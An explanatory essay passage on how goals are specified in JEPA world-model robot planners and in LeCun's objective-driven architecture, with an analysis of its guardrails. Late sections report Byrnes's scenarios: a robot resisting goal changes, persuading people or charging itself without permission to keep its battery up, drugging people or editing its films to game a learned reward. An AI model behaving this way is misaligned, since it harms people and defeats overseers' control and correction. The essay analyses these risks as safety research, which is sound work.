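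The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered remotely. Each clip came with a record of the gripper's position, its angle and how far open it was. The clips included both successful and failed attempts, but they weren't labelled with the outcome or the operator's goal. Given the features of the current frame and a proposed movement, the predictor outputs the features of the next frame. The encoder and predictor together make up V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned".

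The arm then works as follows.

1. A person supplies a goal image. The encoder converts it and the current camera image into features.
2. The planner draws 800 random movements, and the predictor estimates the features that each would lead to.
3. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal image, draws a new batch around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The name for this kind of search is the cross-entropy method.
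4. The arm makes the movement that the search has settled on, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The objective, which Assran and colleagues call an energy, is

E(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁,

where a is the proposed movement or sequence of movements, s is the state of the gripper, z holds the present features, P is the prediction and z_goal holds the features of the goal image. The bars with the small 1 mean the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. Each list has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers.

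Planning again after each movement makes up for a good deal of error. In one test, the energy was lowest for a movement about half as long as the arm needed. An arm that moves half the distance and then plans again from a new image still reaches the target. In the reaching tests, the arm ended within 4 cm of it.

### Results in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues ran the system on arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a VLA that accepts goal images and imitates recorded robot runs, and in the second laboratory also with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. These are the success rates, with ten trials behind each figure:

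| Task | Octo, lab 1 / lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 / lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 20% / 10% | 70% / 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% / 0% | 30% / 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 20% / 10% | 90% / 60% | Not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% | Not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 20% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 0% |
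| Pick up and place a box | 10% / 10% | 80% / 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test. Placing a box requires grasping it first, so the two tests can't have been equally demanding, though with ten trials some of the gap may be chance. The advantage over Octo on cups is too large to explain by chance.

V-JEPA 2-AC plans faster than Cosmos. It took 16 seconds to choose one movement, while Cosmos took four minutes and tried only a tenth as many candidates. A pick-and-place run has 18 movements, so planning one takes about 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC.

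Swapping in Cosmos changed the objective as well as the predictions, even though the goal photograph stayed the same, because the experimenters measured the distance to the goal image in Cosmos's own features. Chu and colleagues want to distinguish wrong predictions from a wrong objective, but this is hard with an image goal because both depend on the encoder.

### Who supplied the goal

The robots in both laboratories used the same weights and code for every task. Only the photographs differed between "grasp the cup" and "put the box down over there". This amounts to a replacement test, and it shows that the goals came from the people who supplied the images.

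For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three goal images: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner needs the extra images because it looks only a short way ahead, just one movement in the comparison with Cosmos. With only the final image, it could reduce the distance to the goal by moving the empty gripper to the position shown and leaving the object behind.

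People broke up the task for V-JEPA 2, whereas in Gemini Robotics an orchestrator does this. The planner followed a fixed schedule, using the first image as its goal for 4 movements, the second for 10 and the third for 4, then stopped. The system did not check whether the gripper had closed on the cup before switching images, so after a failed grasp the arm would still move to the destination without the cup. It also had no component that could block a movement for being a bad idea. The designers limited each movement to about 13 cm, but mainly because the training videos contained few larger ones.

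The same paper includes a language model, but it neither controls the arm nor describes what the arm does. Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the pair to answer questions about videos. The pair set records for its size on several tests. The language model sends nothing to the planner, so removing it would not change any row of the table. Cicero's message writer, by contrast, could change what other players did.

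Assran and colleagues list the need for image goals as a limitation, and say that outside a laboratory it may be more natural to state a goal in words. They suggest training a model to convert a sentence into the planner's features, possibly starting from the video question-answering work, but leave this to future research. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before one worked, because the predictor must infer from the picture alone which way is left for the arm. They expect longer tasks to be hard, since prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially with their length.

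### The cup and the drawer

A photograph doesn't record why someone took it. Suppose an owner wants a cup on its mat and photographs it there, next to a drawer that happens to be shut. For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder outputs only two features, how close the cup is to being on the mat and how far open the drawer is. The goal is then (1, 0), with the cup on the mat and the drawer shut.

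The arm has found two plans. In one, the cup reaches the mat but the arm's elbow catches the drawer and pulls it open, which gives (1, 1). In the other, the arm stops with the cup 60% of the way there and the drawer shut, which gives (0.6, 0). The energies are

|1 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 1 and |0.6 − 1| + |0 − 0| = 0.4,

so the planner picks the unfinished task. An owner who cared only about the cup would have picked the other. A plan that also closed the drawer would cost 0, but a planner that looks one movement ahead may never find it.

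Nobody chose these weights, and unlike the garden robot's penalty for crossing the flower bed, they aren't written down as numbers that anyone can read. The cup's weight depends on how many of the encoder's numbers change when the cup moves, and by how much. If three features followed the cup and one followed the drawer, the unfinished plan's penalty would be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the planner would choose the open drawer. With the real encoder, a drawer front that fills a quarter of the picture probably counts for more than a small cup, because it affects more of the 16 × 16 grid.

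This can be useful, because a goal image in effect specifies that everything else in the frame should stay as it was. If the drawer holds knives and there is a toddler in the house, the goal includes leaving the drawer as pictured, even though the owner never thought to mention it. With a text instruction to put the cup on the mat, whether the drawer is left alone would depend on the VLA's training. But the planner isn't penalized for a puddle hidden behind the cup, and the photograph can't show whether the cup is meant to be full of boiling water.

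Differences between the goal photograph and the scene matter mainly when the arm can affect them. If the owner took the photograph in the morning and the robot works at dusk, the difference in light adds roughly the same amount to every plan's energy, so it doesn't change which plan has the lowest energy.

### What the features leave out

The planner can pursue only the differences between images that the encoder has learned to represent. In the extreme case, which researchers call collapse, the encoder gives every image the same features. Prediction is then perfect, but every plan has an energy of 0, so the goal image has no effect on which plan is chosen.

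V-JEPA 2's training avoids collapse with a slowly updated second copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together, from camera images alone, and prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg. This penalty pushes the features of many different images towards a Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The whole model has about 15 million parameters, compared with up to a billion for V-JEPA 2's encoder. It plans in under a second on four simulated tasks, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model with a ready-made image encoder. The goal is still an image, but the objective is the squared distance, which penalizes a slightly misplaced cup even less. In the drawer example, the objective would be 0.16 for the unfinished plan and 1 for the finished one.

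To study the model's grasp of physics, Maes and colleagues made an object jump to another place or change colour in the middle of a video, and measured how far the actual features then were from the predicted ones. Jumps produced a clear spike in all three environments. Colour changes had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. If features barely move when a cup changes from blue to red, then a photograph of the red cup on the mat is a poor way to specify the red one as the goal, and the planner may score the blue one just as well. This is an inference, since the test measured prediction error and did not involve goals, but both use the same kind of distance.

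### When feature distances match real ones

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when an encoder of this family can be trusted to keep distances right. Their setting is a world with some hidden variables z, such as the position of a cup and the angle of a drawer, which an unknown process turns into images. LeJEPA is a training recipe that makes the features of neighbouring moments as similar as possible while SIGReg keeps the features Gaussian. If the hidden variables are themselves independent and Gaussian, and drift over time in a simple linear way, then the best possible encoder satisfies

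features = Qz,

where Q is a rotation or a reflection. The features are the true variables seen from another angle.

The reason is that nonlinear distortion makes a feature less similar from one moment to the next. Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring moments. A feature that follows it linearly also has a correlation of 0.9, while a purely quadratic feature has 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one has 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Training that rewards similarity between neighbouring moments therefore removes the distortions. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within a broad class of worlds the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution, and they show that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors.

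Rotation doesn't change straight-line distances. So if the features are a rotation of the true state of the world, a planner that minimises straight-line distance in the features picks the same actions as one with access to the true state. Klindt and colleagues prove this for every cost function that rotation doesn't change, including the squared distance in LeWorldModel.

The theorem's guarantee for LeJEPA encoders doesn't extend to V-JEPA 2's L1 distance, because rotating the encoder's representation can change which plan is closest to the goal. Suppose one plan misses the goal by (0, 1) and another by (0.6, 0.6). Their L1 distances are 1 and 1.2, so the planner picks the first. If the encoder had rotated the same world by 45 degrees, the misses would be about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.85, 0), with L1 distances of 1.41 and 0.85, and the planner would pick the second. The straight-line distances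 are 1 and 0.85 in both cases. The theorem also doesn't cover V-JEPA 2's encoder, which was trained differently, but L1 would be unreliable even with a perfect LeJEPA encoder.

The condition on the data is harder to meet. In a simulation of an arm with two joints, Klindt and colleagues trained the encoder on random Gaussian poses, and it recovered about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. They then trained it on recordings of an arm pursuing goals, and the joint angles never explained more than half of the variation in the features. With frames taken one step apart, a linear readout recovered 71% of the variation in one joint and none in the other. A planner using those features, given a photograph of a pose, might set one joint correctly and leave the other where it was.

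Most robot datasets consist of recordings of purposeful movement. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data from something closer to random exploration, which is easy in a simulator but harder in a real kitchen, where the robot could break glasses.

The theorem also doesn't solve the problem in the drawer example. The two features there were the true state of the world, with no distortion, and the planner still left the cup short of the mat. Accurate features guarantee that the planner reproduces the photograph as closely as it can, which was a problem because the photograph contained more than the owner wanted.

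### Later planners

Searching among random movements is slow and often fails on tasks with a lot of contact between objects. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) adds a policy to the world model and trains the two together. Given the goal image, the policy proposes whole sequences of movements, the world model predicts where they lead, and the planner adjusts them to shorten the distance to the goal. On ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. When the goal lay 100 steps away, its success on four of the tasks fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

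The picture sets the goal, and the policy affects how the planner reaches it. The policy learned its proposals from recorded runs, and the objective includes a small penalty for straying far from those proposals, much as Cicero's planner stays near the moves that people would make.

On physical robots, Fu and colleagues used no goal image. They trained the policy on human demonstrations of one task at a time and ran it without planning. So with the same architecture, whoever picks the image sets the goal in simulation, while the people who demonstrate the task set it on the real arm and can't change it without retraining. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, the arm succeeded a third of the time. A variant with V-JEPA 2.1, this year's successor to Meta's encoder, succeeded 35.6% of the time, which is no real difference.

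A learned policy may also protect against a weakness of search. A planner can find movements for which the prediction is too optimistic, just as it can find a critic's errors. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a different model that is also called LeWAM. The planner did better when it searched only among movements that the policy could produce.

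*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies image goals to driving. Its planner compares between 256 and 8,192 candidate routes and picks the one whose predicted view four seconds ahead is closest to the goal image. The goal image is the frame the car's camera recorded four seconds later while a person was driving. On average, the car ended up 4.0 metres from the human driver's position with 256 routes and 2.8 metres with 8,192, mostly because it was too far ahead or behind.

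They say that this kind of planning doesn't explicitly optimise for safety. With 256 routes to choose from, the driving score was 84.1 without its safety terms and 67.3 with them. Trying all 8,192 routes raised these scores only to 86.5 and 72.9. More search brings the car closer to the goal picture, but the picture contains no rule about how to get there. In these tests, the human driver unknowingly supplied the goal. A car on the road has no photograph of the next four seconds, so some other part of the system would have to supply one.

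### A language model that supplies the picture

A language model is an obvious candidate for that job. Fu and colleagues suggest that a high-level planner could split long tasks into sub-goals for LeWAM to carry out, but they haven't built one. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) goes further by connecting generated visual instructions to a robot's action model through JEPA features. It also describes DSWAM, in which a vision-language planner sits above the part that moves the robot. That planner is optional, so DSWAM is convenient for a replacement test. A separate paper, also called *JEPA-WAM* (2026), drops the search and builds a VLA in V-JEPA's feature space, so it is closer to Gemini Robotics than to the planner described here.

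A language model that turned "put the cup on its mat" into a goal image would be translating the request, but it would also have to choose many details the request left out. If the scene included a drawer, the model would have to draw it either open or shut, and the planner would treat that choice as part of the request. With a request as loose as "tidy up", the model would be the source of the goal rather than its translator.

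Assran and colleagues also mention converting words straight into features, which would avoid drawing a picture. But the result would be 360,448 numbers that no owner can read, the same problem as with the vectors in Figure's Helix. A picture is better for oversight because the owner can look at it before the arm moves. If it shows the drawer shut, the owner can say that this doesn't matter, although the planner would then need a way to ignore that part of the image.

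### Nothing in the planner can refuse

V-JEPA 2's planner inherits no safety training from a language model. The encoder learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, and the predictor learned what follows from a movement, but none of the scenes were labeled as bad. If the planner is given a photograph of a phone on a hot cooktop as its goal, it will look for movements that put the phone there. The language model that answers questions about videos might well describe the danger correctly if asked, but its answer would not stop the arm.

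The planner also cannot fail safely when a goal is unreachable. LLM+P's classical planner finds no plan in that case, but V-JEPA 2's planner always produces one, because it picks whichever movements have the lowest energy. An arm given a photograph of a different kitchen will still move towards whatever looks most like it. Designers could make the arm stop and ask when the energy is above a threshold, but the threshold would be difficult to choose, because a difference in lighting can raise the energy of a good plan.

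One advantage of lacking a language model is that the planner cannot take text in a scene as an instruction. If a note on the counter says to put a power bank in water, the planner processes the note only as part of the image.

Both the goal image and the path therefore need safeguards. A person or a vision-language model can check each image before it reaches the planner, which takes one check per task. That would stop the arm from putting the phone on the cooktop, but not from carrying a cup of milk over a power strip, because the goal image shows only the milk in its proper place. To safeguard the path, designers would have to add penalties to the planner's objective, as Yann LeCun's wider architecture does with a separate cost module, or add a veto outside the objective. Fu and colleagues leave this to whoever deploys their model, and state that use on physical robots requires independent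 safety mechanisms.

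## LeCun's objective-driven proposal: goals built into a cost module

V-JEPA 2's planner has no rules about how the arm may reach the pictured goal. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture with a separate module for such rules, but it has not been built as a complete agent. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) calls his text a position paper and expects that making the system work will probably take many years. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* presented the ideas as a preview of a research vision. V-JEPA 2 implements part of the design. It has perception, a world model and a planner, but its only cost is the distance to the pictured goal.

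### Six modules

The perception module estimates the present state of the world from the robot's sensors, and the world model predicts future states from that estimate. The cost module turns any state, present or predicted, into one number, the energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort". The actor, which is the planner, proposes actions, gets their predicted cost, and revises them until it reaches the lowest total it can find. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts all the other modules to the current task.

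The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again, as V-JEPA 2 does. What's new is the content of the cost. LeCun writes it as

C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s),

where s is a state. The terms ICᵢ make up the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training never changes. LeCun's examples for a robot include dangerous heat, excessive force, a low battery, curiosity and the pain of nearby humans. The terms TCⱼ make up the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

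LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But changing the weight of a fixed term still changes how much it adds to the cost. Suppose the heat term is 4 when the gripper is over a flame. With a weight of 1 it adds 4 to the cost, and with a weight of 0.1 it adds 0.4. LeCun recognizes part of this problem, warning that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make an agent's drives, including terms that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control. He suggests adjusting only the weights, but designers would probably also have to prevent the configurator from changing the weights of the safety terms.

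The critic (which can't block anything, unlike an action critic) predicts intrinsic costs that lie beyond the planner's horizon. The memory might hold a record that the battery stood at 30% at two o'clock and that the robot's intrinsic cost was 5 an hour later. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

‖ IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ) ‖²,

so the next time the battery stands at 30%, the critic outputs something near 5 and the planner heads for the charger early. In Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, changes in the critic also stand for the influence of culture, norms and other people. If the critic learns only to predict intrinsic cost, the robot will respect a norm only to the extent that breaking it has tended to lead to hunger, pain or some other hard-wired discomfort.

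In LeCun's paper, the configurator can also use the critic to direct the agent toward a sub-goal, so a single module both forecasts costs and sets goals. The garden robot's terrain model only made forecasts, and it stopped mattering when delivery had no value. A tester couldn't assume that this critic would stop mattering in the same situation.

### Acting without the cost module

Planning takes up the whole world model, so the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. For familiar tasks, LeCun gives it a faster mode, in which a trained policy chooses an action directly from the perceived state. Engineers would train this policy to imitate the actions the planner chose earlier.

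In the fast mode, the agent's policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. The cost module still scores the present state, but only for storage in memory. If the robot learned to carry pots to the sink in an empty kitchen, and a toddler is now standing in the way, a fixed cost for endangering people won't change the policy's movements, so the robot avoids the toddler only if the policy's training covered something similar. In a replacement test, deleting the safety term from the finished robot would change its planned actions at once, but its habitual ones only after retraining.

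Designers could require the robot to plan whenever a person is near, or add a separate check that scores each fast action before the arm moves. Either would sacrifice some of the speed the fast mode is meant to provide.

### Task objectives and guardrails

In his later talks, LeCun divides the objective differently. Slides by LeCun (2023) have a task objective, which measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, made up of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner looks for actions that minimise both. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, applies the task cost to the final state and the guardrail costs to every state on the way. If the guardrails add up like the cost terms in the 2022 paper, the combined objective is

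J = T(s_N) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ · Gₖ(sₜ),

where T is the task cost, s_N the final predicted state, Gₖ a guardrail cost, wₖ its weight and t the time step.

Scoring every state fixes a weakness of V-JEPA 2's planner, which does not account for hazards along the route. For example, a guardrail against holding liquids above electrical equipment would raise the cost of each step in which the agent carries a liquid over a power strip.

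For long tasks, the planner works at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris by planning to get to the airport. Being at the airport becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. LeCun places guardrails at every level. The sub-goals are predicted states in the world model's own features, so an owner couldn't read them without some further tool. In Gemini Robotics, by contrast, a language model writes the sub-goals as sentences.

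### Where the goals would come from

Nobody can run a replacement test on an unbuilt agent, but the paper and slides contain enough to trace most of the objective.

| Part of the objective | Who or what would supply it | What LeCun leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost and guardrails | The designers | The actual terms |
| Critic | Training on past intrinsic costs, perhaps also on demonstrations | How to keep it accurate in new situations |
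| Weights and current sub-goal | The configurator | How it learns to choose them |
| Request | The user | How words become a task cost |

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. It is supposed to split a complex task into sub-goals, but he leaves how it could learn to do so to future research. In the 2024 slides, he still lists learning the cost modules as a problem to solve.

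LeCun gives a few hints about the task cost. One could train a network to measure how far the world is from a desired relationship between objects, such as a nut being on a screw, and the configurator could give it extra inputs that select the relationship. The cost could also be learned by watching experts and inferring what they seem to be optimising. For the spilled drink, the first approach needs someone or something to turn "can you help?" into "the table is dry" and "the glass is in the sink". LeCun's diagram shows no user and no arrow for a request, whereas systems in which a language model writes the objective have a component for this translation.

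The gap matters because the configurator's behavior would depend on how engineers trained it. If they rewarded it for following instructions, it would translate users' requests into tasks for the robot. If they trained it, like the rest of the agent, to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run, it would learn to choose whichever tasks reduce the robot's own discomfort. The robot would wipe the table because people praise it afterwards, or because it finds wiping novel, and would treat a user's request only as a clue to what brings praise. LeCun says in his slides that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans". The architecture permits that, but only if the designers write a suitable cost and train the configurator to minimize it.

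It's also unclear who the designers would be. LeCun wants AI platforms to be open source, with guardrails that everybody shares and models that cultural and interest groups adapt to their own needs. But even if training can't change a guardrail, anyone with a copy of the system can delete the code or weights that implement it. LeCun says the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down the systems of bad people with powerful AI. His answer implies that immutable guardrails can keep an agent's goals from drifting but can't stop its owner from removing them.

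### A language model that turns plans into text

LeCun's reason for putting goals in a cost module is that he thinks language models can't be controlled. His argument is that if each word has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n words stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1% and 300 words, the formula gives about 5%. *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) notes that the formula assumes independent errors. This is a big assumption, and so is the idea that an error can't be recovered from. The Gemini 4 agents that beat Minecraft died 605 times and recovered each time. The arithmetic also applies to a world model that uses its own predictions as input, which is one reason LeCun's agent has to keep replanning.

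LeCun's 2024 list of projects still includes a use for language models, in dialogue systems that plan in the world model's features and use a language model "to turn representations into text". The language model's role would then be similar to that of Cicero's message writer. Training it to refuse would have little effect on what the agent does, so limits on the agent's actions would have to come almost entirely from the guardrails. The same list mentions language models that reason and plan, driven by objectives, so producing text from representations need not be their only role in his research.

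### A guardrail that loses to the task

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot to empty a pot of boiling water into the sink while a toddler is playing on the floor. If the robot carries the pot now, it completes the task, so the task cost is 0, but it brings the water close to the child, so the guardrail cost is 4. If it waits, the task cost is 6 because the task is not done, and the guardrail cost is 0 because nobody is in danger.

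| How the guardrail enters | Carry the pot now | Wait | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Carry |
| Weight of 2 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Wait |
| Weight of 2, and the user says it's urgent, which doubles the task cost | 0 + 8 = 8 | 12 + 0 = 12 | Carry |
| Hard limit on closeness | Not allowed | 6, or 12 if urgent | Wait |

A hard limit removes the dangerous plan before the planner compares costs, so the planner can't choose it however urgent the task is. A weighted guardrail only adds the danger to the child to the plan's total cost, so the planner will still choose the dangerous plan if the safer plans have a large enough task cost.

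In his definitions, LeCun treats guardrails as weighted objective terms, which the planner minimises along with the task objective. Some of his other wording fits hard limits better. He says that these systems "must satisfy objectives" and that guardrails can make them "safe by construction", which minimising a weighted sum doesn't guarantee by itself. In the 2025 slides, a diagram for choosing physics experiments includes constraints "that the trajectory must satisfy". The matching diagram for planning has a guardrail objective in the same position.

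Designers can make a weighted guardrail behave like a hard limit. If they cap the task cost at 12 and every violation has a guardrail cost of at least 4, any weight above 3 is enough. But LeCun would like the planner to use gradients to find which direction to adjust an action, and gradients work best when costs change smoothly. A smooth guardrail cost shrinks towards 0 at the edge of the danger zone. If coming one centimetre too close has a cost of only 0.1, the weight must exceed 120 to rule it out.

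Adding up the cost over time also favors rushing past the toddler with the boiling water, unless another guardrail limits speed. If each step near the toddler has a cost of 1, a slow pass that takes four steps has a total cost of 4, while a fast one that takes two steps has a total of 2. Using the highest cost at any single step instead of the total would remove that incentive.

Both kinds of guardrail depend on the world model. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance that the toddler stays where she is, for a guardrail cost of 0, and a 5% chance that she walks into the robot's path, for a cost of 40. The average is 2, less than the 6 for waiting, so a planner that uses averages carries the pot. A planner that prepares for the worst case compares 40 with 6 and waits. LeCun mentions both options without choosing between them, and lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.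 With a hard limit, the designers would still have to decide how small a chance of hurting the child can be treated as zero.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the problem starts earlier, with the content of the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives good reason to expect a controllable or kind agent that is also capable enough to do advanced research. He says LeCun's paper has only a few sentence fragments on the subject.

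Some of the drives LeCun suggests seem to make an agent harder to control. If a robot's cost module penalizes a low battery, and the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to or to find a way of charging itself without permission. It has similar reasons to act if it predicts that people might cause it pain or leave its curiosity unsatisfied. Byrnes thinks deleting these drives wouldn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach if the agent has resources and nobody can switch it off. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

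LeCun's counterweight is a set of social drives, such as finding praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Since the paper doesn't explain how to build them, Byrnes guesses at a method:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10. They judge whether the robot is interacting with humans, is in human company or is receiving praise, and whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain.
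2. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, in which pain counts against the robot.
3. They train a network to predict the score from any frame, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

A robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, so that they are joyful, free of pain and full of praise. Byrnes sees no strong reason in the design to think the robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

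The deeper problem, he argues, is that two learned parts have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to score scenes that its raters never saw, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans that nobody has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for the lowest predicted cost, which can lead it to plans whose cost the networks underestimate. In one of his examples, a robot gets a good score from films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that certain odd textures raise the score far more than any real person does.

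An immutable cost module would keep an agent from rewriting its cost, but not from fooling an unchanged network, as Byrnes's robot does. Byrnes also expects an agent to resist when people try to change its goals, since with new goals it would do less to achieve its current ones. A fixed cost module could therefore be hard to correct as well as easy to fool.

Evidence from much weaker systems supports the part of the objection about search. The simulated humanoid in Eureka hopped on one foot because its reward allowed it, and planners with learned world models find movements whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The part about resisting people requires a planner that can represent what they will decide next week. V-JEPA 2's planner, which looks one movement ahead, can't do this. But LeCun is proposing a route to human-level intelligence, so his design has to be judged at that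 level, where this seems to me the strongest objection to it.

One reader replied that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's features, not raw video, which might make scenes easier to judge. Byrnes accepted that this could help with the frozen network but pointed out that people would then have to label features they can't interpret. He also asked how a cost can stay fixed if the features keep changing as the agent learns. Suppose a guardrail reads the temperature near the gripper from the first feature, and further training rotates the features so that the first one now holds the height of the table. The rotation preserves distances between states, so a planner with a goal picture is unaffected, provided the software encodes the picture again. But the guardrail would respond to table height instead of temperature, so designers would have to freeze the perception module as well or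 retest every guardrail after each round of learning.

### Replies from Vendrov, Byrnes's readers and LeCun

Before Byrnes, Ivan Vendrov examined the proposal in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*. He expects such an agent to be easier to interpret than many alternatives because it plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. If the robot picks up the pot, an engineer can look up which predicted state had the lowest cost. This depends on understanding the model's hidden states, which Vendrov thinks is feasible.

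Being able to look up the winning state is a real advantage over a single network that goes from images to movements. It lets people find out why the robot edited a film, perhaps in time to stop it, but it doesn't address Byrnes's question because it doesn't supply a better cost. Vendrov himself doubts that anyone could predict whether an agent with simple built-in drives would behave safely, and he expects the outcome to depend mostly on the safeguards that people put around it. He compares the work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers can test each component alone but need constant testing and backups to handle interactions between them.

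Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested adding networks to H-JEPA, the multi-level world model in LeCun's proposal, to translate its states into readable text. The reader also treated immutability as a matter of degree. If the world model's higher levels learned slowly enough, perhaps changing little in five years, the cost terms, the text networks and people's understanding could keep up with them. Two posts followed in May 2023, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* and one about training such an agent on the output of a language model playing an "exemplary actor".

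Slow learning would reduce the problem of the rotated features, but quick learning is much of what LeCun wants from a world model. Someone would need to test the text as they would any narrator's, by changing the underlying state and checking that the description changes with it. If engineers trained the agent on a language model's output, that model would become a source of the agent's goals. This would depart sharply from LeCun's plan to build goals into the cost module, even if the agent kept the architecture in his diagram.

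LeCun's own answers are brief. He says people will solve the alignment problem "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", and that they already know how to design objectives for superhuman entities, because that is what law-making is. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, so people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He adds that people will design the goals and guardrails.

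The point about domination is probably right, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a desire to dominate, since his robot's only goal is to keep its battery charged. The comparison with laws is more interesting, but it also counts against the proposal. Companies look for loopholes much as a planner searches for plans whose assigned cost is too low, and legislators respond by amending the law, sometimes for decades. If nobody may modify the intrinsic cost, designers can't correct it in robots already in use, although they could still issue a new version. Trial and error should work well for a robot arm that rushes past a doll in a test kitchen, but less well for plans that become available only outside the sandbox, which are the ones that worry Byrnes.

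LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, short for advanced machine intelligence. In the 2025 slides, he lists requirements for such intelligence, including that it be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The theorem he published in 2026 with Klindt and Balestriero concerns the world model's features and takes the cost function as given. To support the safety claim, the company would have to publish the cost terms, the rule for combining them and the way it trains the configurator, along with tests in which a strong planner has a clear incentive to get around the guardrails.
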